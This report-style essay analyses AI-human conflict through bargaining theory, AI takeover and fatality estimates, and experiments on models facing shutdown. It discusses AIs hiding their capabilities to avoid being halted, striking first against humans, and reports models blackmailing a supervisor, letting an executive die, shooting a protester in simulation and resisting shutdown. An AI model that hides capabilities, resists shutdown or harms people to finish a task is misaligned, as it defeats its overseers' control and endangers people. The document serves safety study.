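A war would also destroy some of what the two sides were fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point of a bargaining theory of war in 1995, and Goldstein (2025) applies the theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

Suppose the AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. The AI can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − d, so a peaceful settlement leaves an extra d to share. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would prefer any settlement that gave the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

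Neither side has to care about the other for bargaining to work. In Fearon's theory, rational opponents fight only if they have private information, want something they cannot divide, or cannot commit to a deal.

Private information matters because the sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI and humans each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side then demands at least 56 per cent of the original resources, so no settlement can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between AI and humans, because benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory and nobody has fought a war of this kind before. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put humanity's chance of winning at 100 per cent. Goldstein grants that uncertainty alone would not cause a war, since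 both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds.

Each side may also have a reason to mislead the other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers a case where people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and can hide their ability easily enough, they all hide it, including aligned ones that value being allowed to continue. Tests then don't show which AIs are highly capable, which is what people most need to know, and the fact that an AI hides its ability is not evidence that it is misaligned.

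Humans and an AI could bargain even over something they can't divide, such as control of an off-switch. One side could control it and compensate the other, or they could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war but without the destruction. But a loser who could still fight might refuse to accept the result. Goldstein also points out that an AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation. Letting the AI improve itself would strengthen its position, so even a compromise on either issue would change the balance of power.

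### A deal that neither side can promise to keep

A change in power can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose, for example, that humans and an AI are dividing twenty years of output, worth 5 units a year. A war would destroy a tenth of the remaining output and give the winner the rest. The AI's chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points a year for the first few years.

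| Year | AI's chance of winning | Output still to come | AI's expected gain from war | Humans' expected gain from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 18 | 72 |
| 2 | 40% | 95 | 34.2 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 60% | 90 | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| 4 | 80% | 85 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

In year 1, both sides would prefer a deal that gave the AI 23 units over the twenty years and humans 77 to fighting. But by year 2 the AI could expect 34.2 units from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 23. Humans can foresee this. If they wait, they can get at most 65.8 units, made up of all 5 from year 1 and the 60.8 left after the AI receives just enough to keep it from fighting in year 2. An immediate attack gives them an expected 72 units.

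Humans can't credibly promise not to attack either, because the AI can do the same arithmetic and see that they would gain at least 6.2 units by breaking the promise. The AI would rather wait for its power to grow, but it has a reason to strike first if it expects humans to attack and striking first would improve its odds. The humans would be starting a preventive war, begun before the balance of power shifts against them, while the AI would be pre-empting an attack that it expects soon.

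Whether peace is possible depends on how fast the AI's chance of winning rises. If it rose only to 25 per cent in year 2, humans could get up to 78.6 units by waiting, so peace would at least be possible. In this example, a jump of more than about 13 points makes an immediate attack better for humans, however generous the AI is in year 1. Goldstein expects large jumps because new abilities can appear suddenly as developers train bigger models, and because AIs may help to build their successors. He recommends limits on how fast AIs improve. His historical examples of preventive action include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

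In this example, the humans are running out of time, but an individual AI might be too, even while AIs in general were becoming more powerful. If its owner plans to replace it next month with a model that has different goals, it may soon have no chance of achieving its own. It might then take a gamble that an AI with a secure future would refuse.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar stand-off as a game. The AI can stay peaceful or seize control, and humans can trust it or strike first. The game can have both a peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides attack. An AI that expects an imminent attack has more incentive to confront people. Once confrontation would no longer leave the AI worse off, only the violent equilibrium remains.

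A binding promise could avoid this outcome if it were made early enough. Mohseni points out that the promise would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. People would therefore do best to secure it while they still had something to bargain with.

If a war began, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side gets nothing if it shows restraint and its opponent does not, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Human enemies can use borders, cities and the distinction between soldiers and civilians as stopping points. An AI might have no civilians for people to spare in return, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that there would at least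 be a border to respect.

His analysis applies to AIs with roughly human-level power. He suggests that strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on ant-hills.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI cannot own property or make enforceable contracts, and it can expect its owner to replace it. In their model, this puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threats of punishment do little to deter the AI, because it already expects people to turn it off. They also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable.

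They propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might give people a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce many small exchanges, and the prospect of more would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

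An example with numbers invented for this report illustrates how trade changes the choice. Suppose each side gets 3 from mutual peace and 1 from mutual attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. Now suppose that lasting peace would also bring each side trade worth 10. Staying peaceful with a peaceful opponent now gives 13, compared with 4 for a surprise attack. But against an opponent who is going to attack anyway, attacking still gives 1 and staying peaceful gives 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable if both sides expect peace, but it doesn't create that expectation.

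Some argue more broadly that AIs would gain more by trade than by war even without special reforms. A capable AI could become rich by selling its work and avoid the risk of a failed takeover. It might also want secure property rights as protection against other AIs. This argument is persuasive for an AI that is one power among many, but such an AI could also trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win. Trade among AIs also wouldn't guarantee anything for people. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if some AIs were aligned, they might win humanity a share of resources by bargaining, but that people could do much worse if the AIs fought one another.

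Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect this protection to last longer than many think, because people might keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AIs were better at all of it. But in a passage that Mohseni quotes, they make an exception for the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

### A superintelligence that lives off people

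Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain a superintelligence that cared nothing for people. In his example, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, but people own the zinc. If governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish, it does better by stealing in any single encounter, but it would not necessarily take everything.

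Suppose other superintelligences control neighbouring areas. People can leave if the local AI takes too much, so it may take a moderate amount each year to persuade them to stay. Let S be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, and s what it gets in each later year after people have left. T is what it gets every year by taking a moderate amount. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that it gives to next year compared with this year, it will be moderate when

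**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ must be at least two-thirds.

The same condition applies to an AI with no rivals. People cannot leave, but they have less reason to work if the AI takes everything, so its later takings still fall to s. A patient AI will therefore tax people and leave them enough to keep producing. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

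Even if the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until it pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it will pay if it values future zinc enough.

These restraints might keep people alive without making their lives good. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would have a reason to feed and educate them if that made them more productive. Such people would still be disempowered.

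All of this assumes that the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends the assumption by arguing that the AI would have better uses for its time than making zinc. Suppose instead that machines can do all the work more cheaply, even after allowing for the land and energy that people need. The AI then gains nothing from future human output, so T and s fall to zero, but S stays positive because people still own land, metal and buildings. The condition becomes δS ≥ S, which is impossible when δ is below 1, so even a very patient AI gains more by taking everything.

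Once an AI is self-sufficient, it loses nothing when people move to a rival's territory, and it gains nothing by taxing them or paying for their work in advance. Sanctions weaken too, since people can't restrain the AI by cutting off electricity or computing power that they no longer supply. Thompson suggests that people could bribe such an AI to limit the harm it does, but they would need something it wanted.

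The redundancy argument strengthens the obstacle argument because an AI with no use for people loses its selfish reasons for restraint. But if people also have nothing the AI wants, S is zero and it may ignore them.

Mohseni combines people's usefulness and their power to do damage in one condition. Let θ be the fraction of its output that an AI could produce without people, γ the fraction that a conflict with them would cost it, and x the share of resources that people would need to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI does not care about people, it will leave them better off than before only if

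**(1 − θ) + γ > x**

Suppose people need 10 per cent of resources. An AI that could produce 97 per cent of its output without them, and would lose another 2 per cent in a conflict, would lose 5 per cent in total by attacking. It therefore has a reason to give up at most 5 per cent, which is half of what people need. As an AI's output grows, people's power to deter it can shrink even if they remain as dangerous as before. Damage worth 20 units is 20 per cent of the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but 0.2 per cent for one that produces 10,000.

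Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AIs will depend less on people as they grow more capable. If they do, avoiding war may not be enough, because bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if negotiations failed, and this could be less than they had before AI. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have.

### When attacking would make sense

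An AI would have a strong reason to attack people as a threat if four conditions held together. First, its chance of success would have to be good enough compared with what it could get peacefully. Second, its opportunity would have to be closing, perhaps because its owner planned to replace it or someone was building a rival. Third, there would have to be no deal that both sides could trust. Fourth, people would have to be able to interfere with its goals, and it would have to have no easier way to stop them than attacking.

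All four would rarely hold at once. An AI weak enough to fear shutdown will often be too weak to expect victory, while one that could easily win can probably protect itself without a war. The danger is greatest between these extremes, when each side could seriously harm the other. Faster progress would shorten that period, but it would also make promises harder to trust and give people less time to make and test agreements.

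Once an AI had outgrown this period, its main selfish reason to remove people would be the resources they hold.

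## What an AI would gain by taking Earth's resources, and why it might spare people

Suppose people can no longer threaten an AI and have no work to offer it. Under the accounting rule, the AI would then weigh the resources they hold against the effort of removing people and the value of living humans. Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for people would still kill them, without needing a special reason. Plants and animals store energy that it could burn. They also depend on the Sun, and would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's light.

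Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy if it exceeded the energy needed to collect it. A common objection is that the rest of the solar system holds vastly more energy than Earth's living things, but Soares answers that the AI can take both. He similarly argues that an AI able to rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner would do that instead of trading with you.

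The argument works for an AI that always has a use for more energy and places no value on people. But it shows only that such an AI would gain something by taking Earth's resources. If the gain is tiny, even a weak reason to spare people could outweigh it, so the size of the gain matters.

### The energy in living things

Soares suggested that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day. He warned that he was quoting from memory and had not checked the figure for years.

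Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases nearly 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so each kilogram of carbon corresponds to about 40 million joules. All living matter therefore holds about 2.2 × 10²² joules.

According to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), about 1,360 watts of sunlight reach each square metre that faces the Sun above the atmosphere, and Earth reflects about 30 per cent of it. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this leaves 238 watts per square metre, or about 10²² joules a day for the planet. Burning every living thing on Earth would therefore yield about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days. That is nearly three days' worth of the sunlight that reaches the surface, because the atmosphere absorbs some of the light. On land, where most living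 matter is, the organisms on an average square metre hold about as much energy as that square metre receives from the Sun in a week. Soares's figure was a little high, but not absurd.

The energy in two or three days of the sunlight reaching Earth might matter to an AI that was still confined to Earth and needed energy quickly. It would be negligible to an AI that had enclosed the Sun, because that AI would collect the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

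Human bodies are worth far less. A body stores roughly 500 million joules, mostly as fat, so eight billion of them hold about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in half a minute. Together they make up less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass. Yudkowsky's line about atoms is correct in principle, but an AI would have little reason to use ours unless it wanted nearly all the matter available.

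### Heat as a by-product

An AI's industry could kill people without using anything from their bodies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in the comments, thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere.

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The planet can get rid of more heat only by becoming warmer, because a warmer surface radiates more into space. Let Q be the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, F the 238 watts per square metre that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and T₀ the present average temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The formula that Balbi and Lingam use for the warming is then

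**ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]**

The fourth root appears because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The table shows what happens as that power doubles repeatedly.

| Doublings from 20 terawatts | Power (terawatts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) |
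|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 11 |
| 12 | 81,920 | 161 | 40 |

The warming becomes noticeable after six or seven doublings. After nine, it reaches 6 degrees, which some ecological models suggest could cause global biodiversity to collapse. Shortly after the tenth, it passes 12 degrees, at which heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Just after the twelfth, it approaches the point where the planet could start to lose its water.

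Human energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, nine doublings would take more than three centuries, while a robot economy that doubled every year would need nine years. These temperatures also exclude warming from any greenhouse gases the industry released, and Balbi and Lingam expect their formula to understate the real warming.

An AI could do less damage by using solar panels, since most of the light they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by reflecting less light than the ground they cover, and this extra heat is at most about 30 per cent of the power they collect. But panels need land, and covering the entire planet with them would leave no light for crops. Even if those panels were perfect, they would let power use double only about thirteen times from its present level. The AI could also move its industry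 into space, where its waste heat would not reach us.

Deaths as a by-product of an AI's activity are more plausible than a harvest of bodies. Harvesting bodies would take effort and yield almost nothing. Protecting people by not heating the planet would also take effort, so an AI that doesn't care either way would probably leave the bodies alone and let the planet heat up.

### What sparing people would cost

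An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy, the fraction that reaches Earth as sunlight. People could survive on much less sunlight than Earth receives. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the power that all human bodies run on at 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

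Keeping people physically alive would also delay an AI's industrial expansion. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI by about a month, though he thought people who expect extremely fast progress might say hours or days.

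A month matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because space is expanding. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), distant galaxies are moving away from us at an increasing rate, so anything that sets out later can never reach as far. Even at the speed of light, a traveller leaving today could reach less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see. All this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. The loss from waiting is small, however. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts it at about one part in five billion each year. A month's delay would therefore cost

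**1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 1/60,000,000,000**

or about 17 trillionths of everything the AI could ever reach.

This is close to Christiano's own guess that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. At Ord's rate, an AI would lose a trillionth by waiting about two days and a billionth by waiting five years. Christiano compared this with human spending. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, so an AI that gave up a trillionth of its resources to spare people would be as generous as a humanity that spent $100 a year on some cause. The month's delay would correspond to about $1,700 a year from everyone on Earth combined.

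The region of the universe still within reach contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. Waiting a month would put about a third of a galaxy, or some 17 billion stars, permanently out of reach. Whether that loss is trivial to an AI depends on whether it cares about the fraction of stars lost or the number.

### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano argued that sparing people would take so few resources that even a slight preference about whether they live or die would matter more. He noted that human societies spend far more than a trillionth of their income on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy too, and knew of no realistic example of a mind that would reliably care nothing for the civilisation that made it.

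Soares did not contest the arithmetic. He replied that his post was about an AI that is utterly indifferent, and that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, because the concern has to last as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its values. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in his essay on sunlight. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and says Arnault could certainly give you $77 if he wanted to. The essay is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system will protect us by itself, but it doesn't rebut Christiano's view that an AI would have to want to spare people and quite likely would.

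The comparison with human generosity is only partly reassuring, because people spend money on protecting animals but much more on eating them. An AI with many preferences might likewise have a small one in favour of people and a larger one that happens to be bad for them.

An AI might also care about the wrong thing. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he would still count us as killed if it replaced us with a version it preferred. He suggested that, similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered. One reader of Greenblatt's notes expected that if some of our training survived in an AI's goals, the usual result would be crude simulated humans who spent all day praising its work. A commenter on the same notes listed other small preferences that could be fatal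 to us, such as wanting the Earth to be beautiful, law-abiding or free of cancer.

Greenblatt answered that an AI could keep people alive with few resources while doing something else with the planet. That seems right if the AI's odd preference is about the planet, since it could move people into a shelter. The answer is weaker if the preference is about people.

Another commenter on Soares's post thought that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone because they were already there. Many people hold this value, and replacing existing humans with happier ones would not satisfy it. However, nobody has shown that training would produce it in a form that survived a takeover, and an AI that had seized power from people would already have violated at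 least one of their boundaries.

### Fractions or stars

Even an AI that cared about living people might not spare them. The commenter who listed the fatal preferences also argued that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you buy only peaches unless you want variety, rather than making 1 per cent of your fruit apples.

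The reader who expected simulated praise gave the example of an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. It would therefore leave a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth, which would mean giving up less than a billionth of one star. The reader thought it would also slow its expansion to avoid killing people. But a month's delay would lose it at least 17 billion stars, about 2,000 times the value it places on humanity, so it would accept a delay of at most about twenty minutes to spare us.

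Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant a real willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything. He conceded that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not have it, because it would have no reason to favour the people already using the matter. But he noted that humans often care about more than final arrangements. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

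The commenter is right that this willingness is an additional assumption, but Greenblatt is right that it is an ordinary one for people, who are usually no more willing to kill for a galaxy than for a fortune. As in the earlier disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney, the question is whether an AI cares only about outcomes or also about what it does to reach them. An AI that chooses only by how many stars it would gain could be fond of people and still not delay for their sake.

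### Payment by others

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. An AI that spread through space might one day meet alien civilisations, some of which might trade for living humans. Soares found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, although he did not think people had this in mind when they asked why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

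The more unusual possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate without communicating. Suppose you and someone on another planet can never exchange messages, but each of you knows how the other reasons. Each of you wants something done on the other's planet, and will do the favour only if you predict that the other will too. If you both make that prediction correctly, you both get what you want.

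In the same way, an AI that had taken over the Earth might reason that people had kept control of their AIs in some distant part of the universe, or in another branch of reality if quantum mechanics implies there are many. Those people might be willing to use a little of their wealth for whatever this AI wants, if it is the kind of AI that spares humans. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't need the careful predictions. An AI may take its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose, so if it is kind to the weak, perhaps others like it are kind to whatever it cares about.

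Christiano described a version based on simulations. A civilisation that survived could create simulated AIs, let them believe they had defeated their makers, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that had actually won could not rule out being in such a test. Suppose it put the chance of this at one in a million, and valued the reward for kindness at a ten-thousandth of everything it could otherwise hope for. The expected reward would then be one ten-billionth of that total, about six times what it would lose from a month's delay.

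Small probabilities can therefore be enough, but this also makes the argument hard to trust. The AI would have to consider every other party that might be watching, including any that would reward something else, and it would have to accept this unusual style of reasoning. Soares said that evidential cooperation had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely. The reader who proposed the example about stars thought that worlds where humanity survived might be too rare to have much to offer, and that aliens would need a very particular sort of kindness, such that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for their sadness at the loss of humans.

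Greenblatt accepts that most outsiders may have better uses for their resources. He thinks a small fraction of these outsiders would be enough, because the AI would need so little in return for sparing people, and he sees little reason for anyone to reward it for harming them. This is a fair reply to the worry that the two kinds of offer would cancel out. But his argument still depends on the AI taking such offers seriously before it has done anything irreversible.

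### When a small reason is not enough

The estimate of a small loss assumes that the AI is patient. If it instead values everything 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about 0.4 per cent of all it expects to gain, 250 million times the loss from the expansion of space. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are also more likely to accept a deal with people, and less likely to take over because they care less about rewards that arrive after a long struggle. These tendencies make an impatient AI less likely to end up in charge of the Earth, but they wouldn't protect people if one did.

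An AI could lose even more by protecting people if it has a rival. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and that they will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industrial strength. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half its rival's industry and gets a third of the universe instead of half. It loses a sixth of the reachable universe, ten billion times what it would lose from the same delay without a rival.

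Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs as a group gain very little from acting a few days sooner, but one AI could gain a great deal over the others by doing so. Soares doubted that such contests would last long, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, people have less to fear from such contests, but their survival depends on the preferences of one AI. Competing AIs might also agree to protect the Earth and each give up some resources to do so, although a long contest could favour AIs that never give up any.

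An AI might also have a slight wish to keep humans alive and neglect to act on it. People and organisations rarely attend to their smallest priorities, even those that need few resources, because noticing and arranging things takes effort. You may sincerely want a distant pond to stay clean and never do anything about it. Greenblatt thinks the same could happen with an AI but considers it unlikely. An AI that was reorganising the planet's entire industry would be better placed than most of us to deal with small matters along the way.

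Some ways of sparing people would take fewer resources than others. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people alive in a shelter would take even less. Copying their brains into software might take only about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about us might therefore choose to copy us into software, which many people would not regard as survival.

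### How many people would die

Greenblatt's notes give the most detailed estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent, or copies them into software when they would not accept this on reflection. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

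He begins with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive and, if they did, a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough, because of things like impatience, races and neglect. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that such a motive exists and is enough. He then adjusts for two possibilities. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive, which reduces the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 per cent. They also might not want to expand rapidly at all. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

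| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| A desire to kill people or remake them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself and holding on to power | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die in expectation |

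The final figure is an average that combines a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies with a 75 per cent chance of some other outcome, in which about 35 per cent of people die on average. The result is 51 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 50.

Every figure in this calculation is an estimate based on judgement. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In earlier comments on Soares's post, he had lowered his estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people from 50 per cent to about a third, and then to perhaps 20 per cent.

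The 85 per cent figure matters most, and his critics dispute it. The reader quoted above put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare us at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we use 12.5 per cent and keep the 15 per cent chance that such a motive fails to protect people, the chance that it protects them is only about 10 per cent. The chance that industry kills a high fraction of people then rises from about 25 per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

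Another writer, Levin, gives estimates which suggest that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. He puts the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo, at 29 per cent. He gives an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. If we treat the last group as the cases without a takeover, and assume that the middle group averages 50 per cent killed, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4)/37, or 89 per cent.

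Levin differs from Greenblatt mainly in thinking that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He argues that people would fight back as the oceans began to boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks human defences would hold up to a point and then fail all at once, just as death rates in a pandemic jump when hospitals are full. He notes that airliner crashes similarly tend to kill either nobody or everybody on board.

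Levin's point about resistance is strong where the AI's control is incomplete. It is weaker against Greenblatt's estimate for industry, which applies to AIs that already hold effectively all power and could move people out of the way. The comparison with airliners is less convincing, because passengers share one impact, whereas eight billion people are spread over a planet, and wars and plagues have often killed a third or a half of a population. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh up galaxies rationally, since present systems often seem to misbehave in confused or erratic ways. If so, we can infer little about what it would do from calculations of how much it would lose by a month's delay.

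Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than either of them. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) summarises their book as claiming that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Soares explained the reasoning on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, saying that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

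In comments under his 2023 post, Soares was more guarded about the details. He did not claim to be highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity, perhaps on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. He thought it unlikely that people would simply live on, confined to the solar system, and he considered most of the exotic alternatives to be death in the ordinary sense. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would cause billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. He could not see how anyone could be confident enough about the psychology of advanced AI to put it at 99 per cent.

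Greenblatt does not think disagreements of this size should change what most people do about AI, because even those who survived a takeover would lose control of their future. Soares, too, cares most about what happens to the wider universe. A commenter on his post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. On that view, a warning that everyone will almost certainly die has to be accurate, just as climate campaigners should not claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

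## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems that meet human obstacles

During 2025 and 2026, researchers tested what AI models do when a person obstructs their task or is about to switch them off. Some models threatened, deceived or harmed the person, usually in a simulation. A model might do this to finish its task, to preserve itself for its own sake, or to gain lasting power over people. The obstacle argument assumes an AI with lasting goals, and a model that harms someone over a task it will finish in an hour may not have any. Its behaviour is still evidence about the argument's premise that nothing else the AI values outweighs what it would gain by harming people.

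### A person in the way

In the best-known test, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

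In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*. Willison writes, in a post of the same name, that the study tested 16 models and found that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's later report, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

In another of the study's scenarios, a company's chief technology officer was stuck in a room where the oxygen and temperature were falling, and the model often let the executive die by not reporting the emergency. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers themselves called the scenario "egregious" and "highly improbable". The post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* blames unclear instructions for such behaviour, but it also reports that explicit safety warnings in the prompt did not eliminate the blackmail or the deaths.

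In these scenarios, the values developers had trained into their models did not reliably outweigh even the modest goal of an office assistant. This supports the premise that nothing outweighs the gain, at least for some models in some situations.

In a simulation published on 30 November 2026, five models each controlled an armed robot that had to deliver a package, in 450 runs across three scenarios. In one scenario, a protester who was endangering nobody kept the robot from opening a warehouse door. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, according to *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet*, a report by the Romanian news site Ziare.com. When the researchers later asked the model to justify the shooting, it described the shooting as a needless escalation. In another scenario, a man was beating a warehouse worker with a bat. GPT-5.6 shot him in 13 of 30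 runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 20, though defending the worker was a possible reason for these shootings. The other three models never fired.

The protester was literally an obstacle, and GPT-5.6 had nothing to gain from the shooting except delivering the package. The result is evidence of harm done to finish a task. It doesn't show that the model valued its survival, because nobody was threatening to switch it off.

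### Requests to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested more directly whether models resist shutdown. They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to switch it off. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

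Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the experimenters had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The effect of clearer instructions is more informative. When a user message told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the experimenters told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Existential Indifference* (2026), which puts the number of trials at more than 100,000, reports resistance of up to 97 per cent under some explicit instructions not to interfere.

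Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, then ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure of compliance (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*). The model counted as complying only if its next action triggered the shutdown, so even looking at a file first was scored as a failure.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once, in 1,000 trials |
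|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

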